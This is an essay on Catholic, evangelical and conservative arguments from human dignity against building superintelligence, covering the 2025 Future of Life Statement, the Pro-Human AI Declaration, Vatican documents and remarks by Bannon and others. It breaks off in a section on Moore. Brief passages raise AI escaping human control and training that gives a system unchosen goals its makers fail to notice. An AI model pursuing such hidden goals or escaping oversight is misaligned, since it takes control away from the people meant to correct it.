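# Religious and conservative arguments from human dignity against superintelligence

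## The 2025 Statement and the meanings of human dignity

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that would outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies openly aim to build it. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published a Statement on Superintelligence whose signers want to prohibit its development. The signers include AI scientists, who had also signed earlier warnings, along with two of the best-known conservative broadcasters in America, two evangelical leaders and a Franciscan friar who advises the pope on AI.

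Much of the public argument about superintelligence concerns extinction risk, the chance that advanced AI kills all or nearly all people. Religious and conservative critics often share that fear, but some also object that superintelligent machines would violate human dignity, the worth of a human being that others must respect. This objection might well hold even if the machines were proven safe.

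### What the signers ask for

The Statement proper is a single sentence. Its signers want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", and they set two conditions for lifting it. One is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The other is "strong public buy-in". The institute's press release, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, contains this text along with the organisers' definition of superintelligence, the one that turns on "most cognitive tasks". (The copy on the institute's website bears the date 27 March 2026. The launch was five months earlier: Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI labs*, was reporting it before nine in the morning on 22 October 2025.)

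The short introduction above that sentence sets a different threshold. In the version reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, superintelligence would significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. If a system beat every human at most cognitive tasks but remained worse than a competent person at a fair number of others, the prohibition would cover it under the press release's definition but not under the introduction's.

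The Statement mentions dignity only in its introduction, in a list of concerns. The list begins with economic obsolescence and disempowerment, meaning the loss of human control over work, politics and the future, whether or not anyone dies. It continues with "losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity, and control" and ends with national security risks and possible extinction. Neither condition for lifting the prohibition refers to dignity. If scientists agreed that superintelligence would be safe and controllable, and large majorities wanted it, the prohibition would end on its own terms, even if some of its religious signers still thought that building such a machine degrades human beings.

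The second condition does leave room for those signers' objection, because a public that finds the project degrading can withhold its support, but dignity then counts only as far as it persuades people. Both conditions are also vague, since the Statement has no procedure for certifying a scientific consensus, no figure for "strong" support, and no definition of which public has to agree. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, describes the proposal in the press release as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. On his reading, someone could sign without objecting to superintelligence itself.

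### Who signed

Steve Bannon, host of the *War Room* programme and once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Glenn Beck, the talk-show host behind Blaze Media, both signed the Statement. *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025), a Reuters report carried by The Star, linked the support of figures like Bannon to possibly growing unease about AI on the populist right, at a time when many people with Silicon Valley ties hold influential posts in the Trump administration. The evangelical signers include Johnnie Moore of the Congress of Christian Leaders and Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals. The friar Paolo Benanti draws on Catholic teaching.

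Other signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, called this the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

On the evening of launch day, the Future of Life Institute reported more than 15,000 signatures. The Center for AI Safety soon reported over 50,000, and by mid-June 2026 the institute's website listed 134,015. The institute's March 2023 letter, which asked AI labs to pause training their most powerful systems for six months, has 31,810 signatures on the *FLI Open Letters* page. Members of the public could sign the 2025 Statement online, subject to email verification and spam filters, so the total measures reach rather than expert opinion.

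### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

On 4 March 2026 the institute announced a longer document, the Pro-Human AI Declaration, in which religious and conservative organisations had a larger part. According to the launch release, Hardin (2026), *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human”*, its drafters wrote it over several in-person workshops and finished it after the coalition met in New Orleans to ratify it. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that about 90 political, community and thought leaders attended the New Orleans meeting, held in a Marriott hotel, and that none of them knew who else was coming until they walked into the room. Nguyen dates the meeting to early January, but the institute's own document gives 26 to 28 January.

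The backers include the Congress of Christian Leaders, the G20 Interfaith Forum Association, the Institute for Family Studies (a research group that promotes marriage and family life) and Organized Intelligence (an initiative that brings together Latter-day Saint voices on AI). Bannon, Beck, Moore and Kim endorsed it as individuals. So did people and organisations they agree with on little else, including the American Federation of Teachers and the Progressive Democrats of America. According to the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), 908 individuals and 313 organisations have endorsed it. The alliance across parties was still active in September 2026, when Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders both called for stronger oversight of AI at a Pro-Human Assembly, as Stan (2026) reported in *Hit the brakes*.

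In the document version of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), the Future of Life Institute alone signs the preamble, while the signatories agree "with the spirit of" the 33 principles that follow. In the preamble, the institute contrasts a "race to replace" human beings with a better path, on which controllable AI tools would "enhance human dignity" and strengthen families and communities. The word "dignity" appears in none of the 33 principles, and its only other appearance on the Declaration's website is in a supplement from the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation. As in the 2025 Statement, dignity helps to explain why people should act but is not part of what they are asked to do.

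The Declaration repeats the Statement's two conditions for superintelligence, with one small change. The Statement calls for a scientific consensus that superintelligence *will* be built safely and controllably, while the Declaration calls only for a consensus that it *can* be. Taken literally, the Declaration's test is weaker, since scientists might agree that a safe method exists and still doubt that companies in a hurry would use it. The difference may be unintentional.

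Several of the principles seem to express dignity claims in other terms. AI "should not supplant the foundational relationships that give life meaning", and its designers should aim to "empower, rather than enfeeble" the people who use it. Another principle would deny AI systems legal personhood and, oddly, also rule out designing them "such that they deserve personhood". A secular signer can take the second part as a sensible precaution, but a signer who believes that only human beings can be persons in the full sense might think it concedes too much, because it implies that a machine could deserve personhood if someone built it the right way.

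Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies went further than the shared text when he accused Silicon Valley and the federal government, in the launch release, of a "transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". Transhumanism is the project of using technology to take human beings beyond their present limits. The preamble attributes the wish to alter or replace humanity only to "an influential fringe".

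### What "dignity" can mean

Members of a coalition this wide can all use the word "dignity" and mean different things by it. Pope Leo XIV distinguishes four senses of the word in paragraph 52 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, his May 2026 encyclical (a papal letter to the Church and often to the world, among the most authoritative forms of papal teaching). The Vatican's doctrinal office drew the same distinctions two years earlier in its declaration *Dignitas Infinita*.

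Moral dignity concerns how people use their freedom. A torturer acts beneath his dignity, and in this sense he can lose it through his own actions. Social dignity depends on the conditions in which people live, so a family in extreme poverty may have to live in a way unworthy of human beings through no fault of its own. Existential dignity suffers when illness, addiction or despair makes life unbearable, which can happen even to someone with plenty of money and a good home. Ontological dignity underlies the other three and is the worth every person has simply by existing. Nothing can remove it, so both the torturer and his victim keep it.

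A person can lose dignity in one sense and keep it in another. For example, a welfare office might let a computer program decide who keeps a disability benefit. The program marks a woman as a probable fraud, and her payments stop. No official can tell her why, and when she appeals, her case goes back to the same program. She falls behind on the rent, and her neighbours start to think of her as a cheat. Her social dignity has suffered, but her ontological dignity is unchanged. In Catholic reasoning, the office has wronged her because she still has the same worth, and she would have a weaker complaint if her worth had fallen with her income.

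On the Catholic account, no machine, however capable, can take away anyone's ontological dignity. A Catholic who warns that AI threatens human dignity must therefore mean that it would violate that dignity without removing it, or would damage dignity in one of the other senses. People surrounded by better-performing machines might also forget their own worth and treat one another worse as a result. This worry is hard to test in advance, but it does not depend on any machine going out of control.

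Jews and Christians commonly ground human worth in Genesis 1:26–27, where God makes human beings in his own image. The verses do not define this image, and theologians have disagreed about what it is. Some have identified it with reason, which makes a machine that reasons better than any person look like a rival, though a believer can reply that the image is given by God and not earned by reasoning well. Others identify it with the task of ruling the earth, which God assigns in the same passage. For them, letting machines govern the world would mean giving up something God entrusted to people, even if the machines governed well. A third school finds the image in the human capacity for relationship with God and other people, and its adherents have more reason to worry about AI companions than about AI that excels at mathematics.

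Immanuel Kant defended human dignity without relying on scripture. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argued that people must treat humanity, in themselves and in others, never merely as a means but always also as an end. Because of the word "merely", a passenger may still use a bus driver as a means of getting to work, so long as the driver took the job freely and can leave it. But it is wrong to use a person in a way that leaves no room for that person's own purposes. Kant also distinguished dignity from price. Something of equal value can replace a thing that has a price, but nothing can replace what has dignity. This distinction helps to make sense of the phrase "race to replace", since a machine may replace everything a clerk produces without replacing the clerk in Kant's sense.

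Kant tied dignity to the capacity to act on moral reasons, and he did not restrict it to one species. A machine with that capacity would have dignity too, so a Kantian cannot rule out AI personhood in advance. Kantians also face hard questions about infants and people with severe dementia, whom the Catholic account easily includes. But dignity does not increase with ability on either account. A genius has no more of it than anyone else, and a superintelligence would not outrank a human being just by being cleverer.

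### Three objections to superintelligence

Distinguishing these senses of dignity helps separate three objections that people often conflate: superintelligence may kill us, it may take control away from us, and building it or living under it may wrong us even if we survive. All three appear in the signers' remarks in the 2025 press release.

Russell argues from the danger of extinction, and notes that the developers themselves see a significant chance of it. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* (2023) was only about this danger. Its signers wanted the world to treat it as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The objection depends on how likely extinction is, so technical evidence can directly strengthen or weaken it. Anyone convinced that alignment (making AI systems act on intended goals and values) worked reliably would have much less reason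 to raise it.

The actor Stephen Fry fears "a power that we could neither understand nor control", and Kim, too, warns against rushing to build machines beyond human control. This fear could come true without anyone dying. AI systems could run the economy and draft the laws, and do both well, while elections continued but changed nothing. People might live longer and more comfortably than they do now and still have no say in anything important. This is the disempowerment objection, and making the machines behave better would only partly answer it.

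The dignity objection has two parts, the first of which concerns the act of building superintelligence. A company that risks everyone's lives without asking them arguably treats them merely as means, even if things turn out well. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, makes this kind of complaint when he says that nobody who develops these systems "has been asking humanity if this is OK". The second part concerns life afterwards. People could be safe, prosperous and formally in charge, but their social and existential dignity could still suffer if nobody needed their work, advice or company any more. Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, comes close to this when she warns that the pursuit of superintelligence could "undermine the very foundations of our common humanity". Moore calls the creation of superintelligent machines dangerous and immoral. He also stresses that nobody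 knows how to control them, so it is unclear how much of his moral objection would remain if somebody did.

The Statement's conditions answer some of these objections better than others. A consensus on safety would answer the fear of extinction. A consensus on control would only partly answer the fear of disempowerment, because it does not specify who would have control. A superintelligence that perfectly obeyed one company would be controllable, but nearly everyone outside that company would be powerless. The Declaration includes a group of principles against the concentration of power, which the Statement does not address. Public buy-in would partly answer Aguirre's complaint about consent, though a majority would still be accepting the gamble on behalf of people who refused it. It would not satisfy someone who thinks that life alongside such machines would degrade people whether or not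 they had voted for it. In Catholic teaching, a majority cannot sign away a person's ontological dignity, and neither can that person.

In practice the objections overlap. If governing oneself is part of living with dignity, then every loss of control also injures dignity, and for those who find the image of God in the task of ruling the earth, the two are almost the same. To separate them, one has to imagine a superintelligence that harms no one, stops on command, is accountable to everyone rather than to a single company, and has the public's approval. A critic who cared only about survival and control would have no objection to it, so anyone who still objects is making a dignity argument in the strict sense and needs to explain whom the machine or its makers would wrong, and how.

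## Catholic teaching from "Antiqua et Nova" to "Magnifica Humanitas"

The Catholic Church has set out its position on artificial intelligence mainly in two documents, published sixteen months apart. *Antiqua et Nova* (Vatican, 2025) is a note on how artificial intelligence relates to human intelligence. The Vatican departments for doctrine and for culture and education issued it jointly on 28 January 2025, with Pope Francis's approval. *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026) is an encyclical on the same subject, and it carries more authority because the pope teaches in it under his own name.

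The doctrinal office often writes notes to correct errors, but *AI and the Vatican* points out that this one had no such purpose. Filipović, in *Antiqua et nova*, describes the note as a summary of what popes and Vatican offices had already said about AI. News coverage mostly concerned the note's call for oversight and regulation, but the dignity argument depends on its discussion of human nature, which, as Commonweal observed, makes up much of the text.

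### Human intelligence and what machines do

In paragraph 10 of "Antiqua et Nova", the Vatican objects to an assumption it finds behind most talk of AI, that "intelligence" means the same thing in people and in machines. AI researchers usually define intelligence by function, so a system is intelligent if it produces the right responses, however it does so. The Turing Test works this way, since a machine passes if people cannot tell its behaviour from a human being's (11). The Catholic account instead holds that human intelligence belongs to the whole person.

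Part of this account comes from Thomas Aquinas, who distinguished two ways a single intelligence works (14). Reason moves step by step towards a judgement, while intellect grasps a truth directly. A student uses reason to check a proof line by line and intellect to see why the theorem must be true. The Vatican adds that people think as embodied creatures (16–17) and in relationships with others (18–20). Its examples include an artisan who sees a form in raw material and a friend who knows the right thing to say (27). People also learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset (33). An AI system can learn from records of such experiences but has none of its own (31). The Vatican concludes that AI can perform sophisticated tasks but cannot think (12), and that it is a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it (35).

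"Antiqua et Nova" argues in paragraph 34 that if intelligence is only the ability to complete tasks, people who complete fewer of them start to look less valuable. It rejects this "functionalist perspective" because it holds that a person's worth rests on being made in the image of God. An unborn child, an unconscious patient and a suffering elderly person all have that worth in full. The Vatican could therefore accept that a superintelligence outperformed every human being and still deny that performance measures worth.

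### General AI, human survival and idolatry

"Antiqua et Nova" covers superhuman AI only briefly. In paragraph 9, the Vatican defines artificial general intelligence as a single system able to perform any task within the scope of human intelligence, and reports that some people expect it to lead to "superintelligence". Without taking a side, it adds that some fear these possibilities, "even if hypothetical", could eclipse the human person, while others welcome the change.

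"Antiqua et Nova" warns that as systems become better at learning independently, people may become less able to keep them serving human purposes (45). In a passage on autonomous weapons, it notes some researchers' fear that such technology could endanger whole regions or humanity itself, and says that the danger deserves serious attention (101). But it describes misuse by malicious people as the more immediate concern (102). The note repeats Francis's appeal for a ban on the use of lethal autonomous weapons (100) but makes no similar appeal about superintelligence.

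The Vatican also warns against idolatry, the worship of a made thing in place of God. 9colonne's *The Vatican speaks out* summarised this as a warning against deifying AI. In paragraph 105 the Vatican recalls the idols of the Psalms, which have mouths but cannot speak. AI may be more seductive than they were because it seems to speak. People who treated it as a higher being would really be worshipping themselves, since human beings built it from human material, and they would become slaves to their own work. Paragraph 63 similarly warns that someone who replaces God and other people with interactions with technology may end up with "a lifeless image" of a relationship.

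Better engineering would not answer this objection and might well strengthen it, since people are more likely to idolize a wise and reliable machine than one that keeps making mistakes. Someone who doesn't believe in God, and so doesn't fear idolatry as a sin, might still think that people who let a machine decide how they should live have given up something important, even if its advice is good.

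### Leo XIV's statements

Leo XIV became pope in May 2025 and within days told the cardinals that he had chosen his name mainly because of Leo XIII, whose encyclical *Rerum Novarum* (1891) addressed the condition of workers in the first great industrial revolution. He said the Church now offers its social teaching in response to "another industrial revolution" and to developments in AI, and he listed "human dignity, justice, and labor" as what needs defending. The Pillar's reader's guide to the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* includes the passage. In June 2025 he drew on *Antiqua et Nova* in a message to a conference on AI in Rome, warning against confusing access to data with intelligence.

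Pope Leo signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, and presented it ten days later. At the presentation, he said he had listened to scientists, engineers, educators, political leaders and worried families. According to the Pontifical Mission Societies' *Pope Leo Issues 'Magnifica humanitas' Urging the Disarmament of AI*, he had also heard "very troubling voices" about autonomous weapons and about algorithms that can deny people healthcare, employment or security based on prejudiced data. Systems far short of superintelligence can cause both kinds of harm.

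By September 2026 the idea of pausing AI was in the news, and Wysocki (2026), in *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’*, pointed out that Leo had been talking about a pause long before. The encyclical's remarks about pace are more limited than the word "pause" suggests, and are best read as part of its larger argument.

### The argument of the encyclical

Leo begins with two building projects from the Bible. At Babel, people who share one language and one technology build a tower reaching heaven to make a name for themselves, and are scattered (7). In Jerusalem after the exile, Nehemiah inspects the ruined walls in silence, calls the families together and gives each of them a section to rebuild (8). Leo faults the builders of Babel for acting without reference to God, imposing uniformity and sacrificing human dignity for efficiency. He does not object to building itself, and writes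 that technology is not inherently hostile to humanity (4).

The comparison also concerns power. Leo argues that states once directed most innovation, but that the main drivers are now private and often transnational companies, some with more resources than many governments (5). Meanwhile most people watch from a distance and hope for the best (6), unlike the people of Nehemiah's Jerusalem, who each had a part of the wall to rebuild.

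In paragraphs 50 to 53, Leo presents human worth as a gift. People have ontological dignity because God willed, created and loved them, so nobody earns it through their abilities. Paragraph 34 of *Antiqua et Nova* makes the same claim.

He writes that AI imitates some functions of intelligence but has no experience or conscience (97–99). A program might recommend the same prison sentence as a judge, but only the judge can worry afterwards that it was unjust. The Vatican's "Antiqua et Nova" had already argued in 2025 that only human beings are moral agents, who decide freely and accept the consequences (39), and that people must therefore keep ultimate responsibility for decisions they make with AI (44).

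Leo also denies that AI is morally neutral (104). The moral character of a technology depends on how it is designed as well as how people use it. If a company sells software that ranks job applicants by their predicted output, for example, its designers have already decided what makes a worker valuable, before any employer misuses the ranking. *Antiqua et Nova* had made a similar point, saying that technological products reflect the worldview of their developers, owners, users and regulators (41).

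Paragraph 107 bears most directly on AI safety. Much of that field works on alignment, but Leo objects that alignment is not enough if a few people choose the morality. If a company's staff wrote a moral code and trained a very powerful system to follow it faithfully, the alignment work would have succeeded, but everyone else would live under a code they had no part in writing and perhaps could not change.

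For a Catholic, though, that argument is incomplete, because the Church does not believe that people make moral truths by voting on them. Whether a code is right does not depend on how many people wrote or approved it. Leo's point therefore seems to need two parts, one about whether the code is good and another about whether the people living under it have a proper share in governing themselves. Catholic social teaching supports the second part with the principle of subsidiarity, which holds that larger bodies should not take over decisions that smaller ones can make for themselves. The Vatican invokes it in paragraph 42 of *Antiqua et Nova*. It is far from obvious how the principle would apply to a single system that hundreds of millions of people use.

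In paragraph 110 Leo calls for people to "disarm" AI, by which he means freeing it from the race for dominance as well as keeping it out of weapons. He writes there that AI is a power but also "already an environment in which we are immersed". Corre (2026), in *Magnifica humanitas*, identified "disarm" as the word that stands out in the document. Leo admitted at the presentation that the word was forceful, and said that the moment required words capable of "awakening consciences".

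If disarming AI means ending a race, then nobody can do it by improving a model. A laboratory might build a perfectly obedient system to beat its rivals or to give one country a decisive advantage over another, and that system would still be armed in Leo's sense. The usual reply is that a laboratory or country that drops out of the race leaves AI development to less scrupulous competitors. This reply has some force against one competitor withdrawing alone, but much less against a verifiable agreement that binds them all.

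The last stage of the argument concerns limits (112–126). Leo holds that they are part of a good human life, and that humanity must never be "replaced or surpassed". The views he criticizes include transhumanism and posthumanism, which hold that humanity as we know it is not the final or central form of intelligent life. People can learn patience and love through illness, old age and dependence on others, and a project to abolish all dependence would remove these chances to learn. Leo doesn't deny that human beings should want to become more than they are, but under the heading "The authentic 'more than human'", he points to grace, God's freely given help, rather than technology.

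Medicine makes this hard to apply. Vaccines and spectacles overcome human limits, and the Vatican rejoices that technology has remedied countless evils (38), so Leo cannot mean that every limit is good. A Catholic can distinguish healing a person from trying to escape the human condition, but many cases fall in between, such as a drug that doubled the healthy lifespan.

The word "surpassed" is also hard to interpret. Machines already surpass people at arithmetic, and Leo can hardly object to that. Given what he says about worth, he more plausibly rejects the idea that humanity is a stage that something better should leave behind. On that reading, he is objecting to an ambition that some people who build very capable systems don't share.

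### Slowing down, and Benanti's signature

In paragraph 106 Leo speaks of a slower pace in adopting AI. Hospitals, schools and ministries could take longer to start using AI systems while laboratories went on training stronger models at full speed, so a headline saying that the pope wants AI *development* slowed would go beyond that paragraph. Paragraph 107 would give it more support, although there Leo wants politics to be able to slow things down, which is different from demanding a halt. Catholic News Service used Leo's own verb, "disarm", in its headline, *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*.

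Neither paragraph amounts to a call to prohibit superintelligence, and none of the encyclical's headings mentions superintelligence or a prohibition. The nearest is "Underlying narratives: transhumanism and posthumanism", which concerns ideas about humanity's future rather than a particular kind of machine. Popes can call for prohibitions explicitly, as Francis did for autonomous weapons.

Paolo Benanti, the friar who advises the pope on AI, therefore went beyond *Antiqua et Nova*, the main Vatican text on AI at the time, when he signed the 2025 Statement. His signature does not commit the pope or the Church. Catholics who accept everything in the note could reasonably decline to sign, but they could also find reasons in it for signing. In the note, the Vatican worries about weakening control (45), a few powerful companies holding most of the power over AI (53) and threats to human survival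 (101). Moving from these worries to a prohibition requires judging that milder measures would fail, which is more a political and technical question than a doctrinal one.

### How AI could threaten a dignity that nobody can lose

The Vatican insists that ontological dignity "remains intact in all circumstances" (34), which would have to include life under a superintelligence. If so, a warning that AI threatens this dignity looks confused.

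One reply comes from a test that Francis proposed, which the Vatican adopts in paragraph 42. He said new technologies are ethically sound so far as they help people respect human dignity and "increase its expression at every level of human life". Respect for dignity and its expression can grow or shrink while a person's worth stays the same. If a nursing home replaced its night staff with machines that never missed a fall or lost their temper, the residents' families might feel reassured and stop visiting, and soon nobody would talk to the residents except to check that the equipment worked. The residents would have the same worth as before, but the people around them would no longer act as if they did.

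The National Catholic Register's *Human Dignity and Human Frailty at the Heart of ‘Magnifica Humanitas’* adds a second reply, which is that dignity in the ontological sense is fixed, but our understanding of it and of what it requires still has to mature. Presumably that understanding can also decay.

These replies remove the contradiction, but they make the argument depend on a prediction about how people will behave. Chess gives some reason to doubt that prediction, since computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s and people still admire grandmasters and play the game in huge numbers. But spectators value chess partly because human beings are playing it, whereas an employer pays a bookkeeper for accurate accounts and may not care who or what produces them. Paragraph 60 of *Antiqua et Nova* describes another way the damage might happen, in which children who grow up with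 humanlike machines learn to treat people as they would treat a chatbot and see a teacher as a mere dispenser of information. Researchers could test this possibility by following such children over time.

### Whether the teaching underrates capable machines

A critic might also say that the Church reassures itself too easily by denying that AI can think, but *Antiqua et Nova* does not infer from this that AI can never do anything very dramatic. That inference would be wrong, since a chess program can win without an inner life, and a system that ran laboratories or armies could be dangerous without one. The note grants that AI often rivals or surpasses human speed and skill (3), and that control may weaken (45).

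Some of the descriptions of AI in "Antiqua et Nova" encourage complacency, however. In paragraph 8 it presents current AI as "narrow", with separate systems for translating, classifying images and answering questions, but chatbots in early 2025 could already do all three. In paragraph 45 it says that AI systems "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them". Many alignment researchers fear that training may instead give a system goals that nobody chose and that its makers fail to notice. A reader who accepted the claim in paragraph 45 would expect harm to come mainly from bad people giving bad orders, and would be badly prepared for a system that did harm without orders.

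The Vatican also makes some claims about AI that evidence could overturn and others that it could not. In the claim that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment" (32), the word "currently" leaves room for later systems to do better. The claim that no AI application can genuinely experience empathy (61) is about what happens inside the machine, so good performance would not disprove it. Philosophers who think that any system that functions in the right way is a mind will reject the second kind of claim, because they hold that a machine that did everything a thinking person does would be thinking.

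If those philosophers are right, the Church is wrong about machines, but its claim about human worth can survive, because the Vatican attributes full dignity even to an unconscious patient, who is not exercising any intelligence. That patient's worth does not depend on being more intelligent than anything else, so a thinking machine would not reduce it. This holds even though the Vatican calls intelligence an essential aspect of how God made people in his image (1), which might suggest that a thinking machine would share the image or compete for it.

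## The arguments of Bannon, Beck and evangelical leaders

The Vatican set out its reasoning in numbered paragraphs, but the American conservatives and evangelicals who signed the 2025 Statement have mostly explained themselves in interviews, podcasts and short comments. They mix claims about human nature with claims about jobs, billionaires and China, so a signature alone doesn't show which of these mattered to the signer.

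Hardin's launch release names Glenn Beck as a leading media voice but doesn't quote him, so it contains no dignity argument from him. Beck's company, Blaze Media, published *Silicon Rebellion*, a long article on the right's quarrel with AI. Its author, Jon Stokes, co-founded an AI company and doesn't believe in superintelligence, so his views don't show what Beck thinks.

### Bannon on changing the human species

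Steve Bannon gave Stokes his most explicit religious argument in an interview a few days after a conservative conference in December 2025. He said that the Holy Spirit in people "makes us in the image and likeness of God", and added, "And now this is man doing it." Stokes took him to mean that AI developers are playing God, as part of a transhumanist project that is literally blasphemous.

As it stands, Bannon's argument is about an offence against God. A dignity argument also needs a person whose worth the builders fail to respect. His premise could supply one. If people have worth because God created them, then anyone who redesigns a human being treats that person as a product to improve or discard. But this fits gene editing better than superintelligence, which a company could build in a data centre without altering anyone. A Christian might also doubt that man is "doing it", because if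 the image of God comes from the Holy Spirit, no laboratory can produce it. The builders would then be guilty only of the attempt.

Bannon had made a more developed argument in a 2025 interview with The Harvard Salient, a student publication. He described AI, robotics, gene editing, quantum computing and chip design as converging on "enhanced homo sapiens", and expected parents to have to decide within five or ten years whether to enhance their children. He guessed that at least a third of the population would accept a chip or a designer baby if it helped their golf game or got their kids into Harvard. He predicted that once 10 percent had accepted, the share would quickly reach 30 percent, because Catholic, Muslim and Jewish parents who objected would fear that their children would have no opportunities.

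This argument does not depend on any premise about the Holy Spirit. Suppose a selective school admits a hundred children a year by examination, and some families buy their children an implant that raises scores. No law forces other families to follow, but their children are less likely to get places if they refuse, so many give in. When every child has the implant, the school still admits a hundred. A few companies could change the species this way without compelling anyone, which is roughly what Bannon accuses them of doing.

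His percentages are guesses, and families already face a mild version of this pressure from private tutoring. A government could also remove the unfairness by giving every child the implant for free. Bannon would presumably think that was worse, so he must also object to enhancement even when everybody has it. To defend that objection, he needs either his religious premise or a secular replacement for it.

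Bannon is less careful about motives. On his podcast *War Room*, he called Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic "the four horsemen of the apocalypse", without naming a fourth, and accused such people of pursuing eternal life, money and power, as Salon reported. Some investors in AI do hope to live forever, but a builder's wish for eternal life doesn't determine whether the machine is harmless or degrading.

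### Joe Allen's case against transhumanism

Bannon shares much of this vocabulary with Joe Allen, who wrote *Dark Aeon: Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*. Allen is an editor for *War Room*, according to Blaze Media's *The cyborg future is coming*. He calls transhumanism "the great merger of humankind" with the machine in a passage of the book quoted in Academy of Ideas' *The Darkside of AI* (2025).

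Allen objects partly to what this project assumes about the mind. Pageau (2025), in *Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*, introduced a conversation with him as covering "the myth of the disembodied mind". People who hope to upload themselves to computers assume that a person is a pattern of information that could run on other hardware. But if a person is essentially a living body, as the Vatican also holds, the upload would at best be a copy, and the original would still die.

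He also fears that people will accept a rank below machines. Salvo's *The Theocracy of Machines* summarizes his article on Musk and the musician Grimes as describing "a new spiritual order in which humans must ultimately submit to machines". Submission bears more directly on superintelligence than the merger does, since people could obey a machine without having any part of it inside them. The Vatican's warning about idolatry is similar, but it describes a temptation anyone might fall into, while Allen attributes the new order to particular people who want it.

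Superintelligence might still push people to merge with machines. If AI outperformed everyone at most cognitive tasks, the pressure that Bannon expects ambitious parents to feel would spread to anyone who wanted a job, and a brain implant might seem like the only way to keep up. Without some such link, the prohibition in the 2025 Statement would leave much of what Bannon and Allen fear unaddressed, because gene editing and brain implants could go ahead without superintelligence.

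By April 2026 Allen had also started a campaign group, Humans First, which Bannon mentioned on War Room's *Episode 5289* (2026).

Rachel Bovard, another prominent conservative commentator on AI policy, makes dignity her main concern. In a speech to the 2025 National Conservatism Conference, quoted by Stokes in Blaze Media, she called transhumanism "an existential threat to human dignity" and compared it to the serpent's promise in Genesis that Adam and Eve would be as gods. Yet she wants America to develop AI for healthcare, transport and data analysis, and to stay ahead of its adversaries. She accepts AI that helps people with their natural activities but rejects AI that substitutes for human knowledge, relationships or craft.

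Bovard's distinction is hard to apply to ordinary products, since the same translation program helps a tourist and substitutes for an interpreter. It is easier to apply to superintelligence, which by the Statement's definition could substitute for nearly everyone who works with their mind. The distinction therefore supports an objection to superintelligence that doesn't depend on the serpent.

Salon noted that Republican Senator Josh Hawley opposed a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. But a senator might oppose the moratorium to protect children or the powers of the states, so his opposition isn't evidence of a dignity argument.

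### Workers, oligarchs and China

Much of what Bannon says about AI concerns work and power. He told The Harvard Salient that entry-level administrative and tech jobs, the kind people traditionally have in their twenties, would be gone "very shortly", and that blue-collar jobs were not the ones at risk. He later gave a broader warning, reported in AlterNet's *Trump’s former chief strategist now warns his agenda will 'crush the working class'*, and predicted that President Trump's support for AI would badly hurt Republicans in the 2026 and 2028 elections. Both warnings about jobs could prove true if robots later replace blue-collar workers, but he seems to have changed his mind about who will suffer first.

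Stokes, who disagrees with Bannon about superintelligence, partly supports him on jobs. He writes in Blaze Media that his own company has stopped hiring software developers below a very senior level because AI tools do the work of whole teams of junior programmers. His company is only one small firm, however, and he thinks most layoffs that companies had blamed on AI had other causes. He also quotes Amodei, whom Bannon calls one of the horsemen, as saying that democracy depends on "the average person having leverage through creating economic value".

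Amodei's remark helps explain why Bannon treats job losses as a question of who rules. Bannon describes populism as making sure that ordinary people know their place in the social hierarchy is "just as powerful and important as anybody". Workers can strike or quit when an employer needs them, and a government that needs their taxes has to listen to them. If AI replaced those workers, they would lose that leverage even if the state sent them a generous monthly payment. This is mostly the disempowerment objection, though people who lose their leverage may well lose social dignity too.

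Bannon agrees with Senator Bernie Sanders about AI companies. At the Pro-Human Assembly in September 2026, he said Americans would not be "supplicants to the oligarchs anymore" (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). He also accused AI executives of wanting to keep the profits while the public bore the risks, including possible bailouts (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*). Sanders had just warned that AI might escape human control, and Bannon praised him for "a great job of summarizing the risk". Neither report quotes Bannon on God or the human species. He may have chosen his words for a mixed audience, but each report quotes only a few of his sentences.

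The two men disagree about China. Sanders wants Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wants to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party and stop the party from getting chips. Bannon had complained to The Harvard Salient that Silicon Valley used the Chinese threat to demand public money and avoid being broken up. A quarantine might weaken that excuse by letting America slow down without falling behind, but only if China couldn't make good enough chips itself.

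Bannon's quarantine makes sense as a policy for American advantage, but it is harder to justify from his claims about the human species. If superintelligence would degrade human beings, it would degrade Chinese people as much as Americans. On this point the dignity argument favours Sanders, because a quarantine without a treaty would leave Chinese laboratories free to keep trying to build superintelligence.

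### Moore, Kim and the meetings in Rome and Athens

In the 2025 release from Hardin, Johnnie Moore calls for rapid development of AI tools that "help cure diseases and solve practical problems", but says building superintelligent machines is dangerous, immoral and "completely unnecessary".

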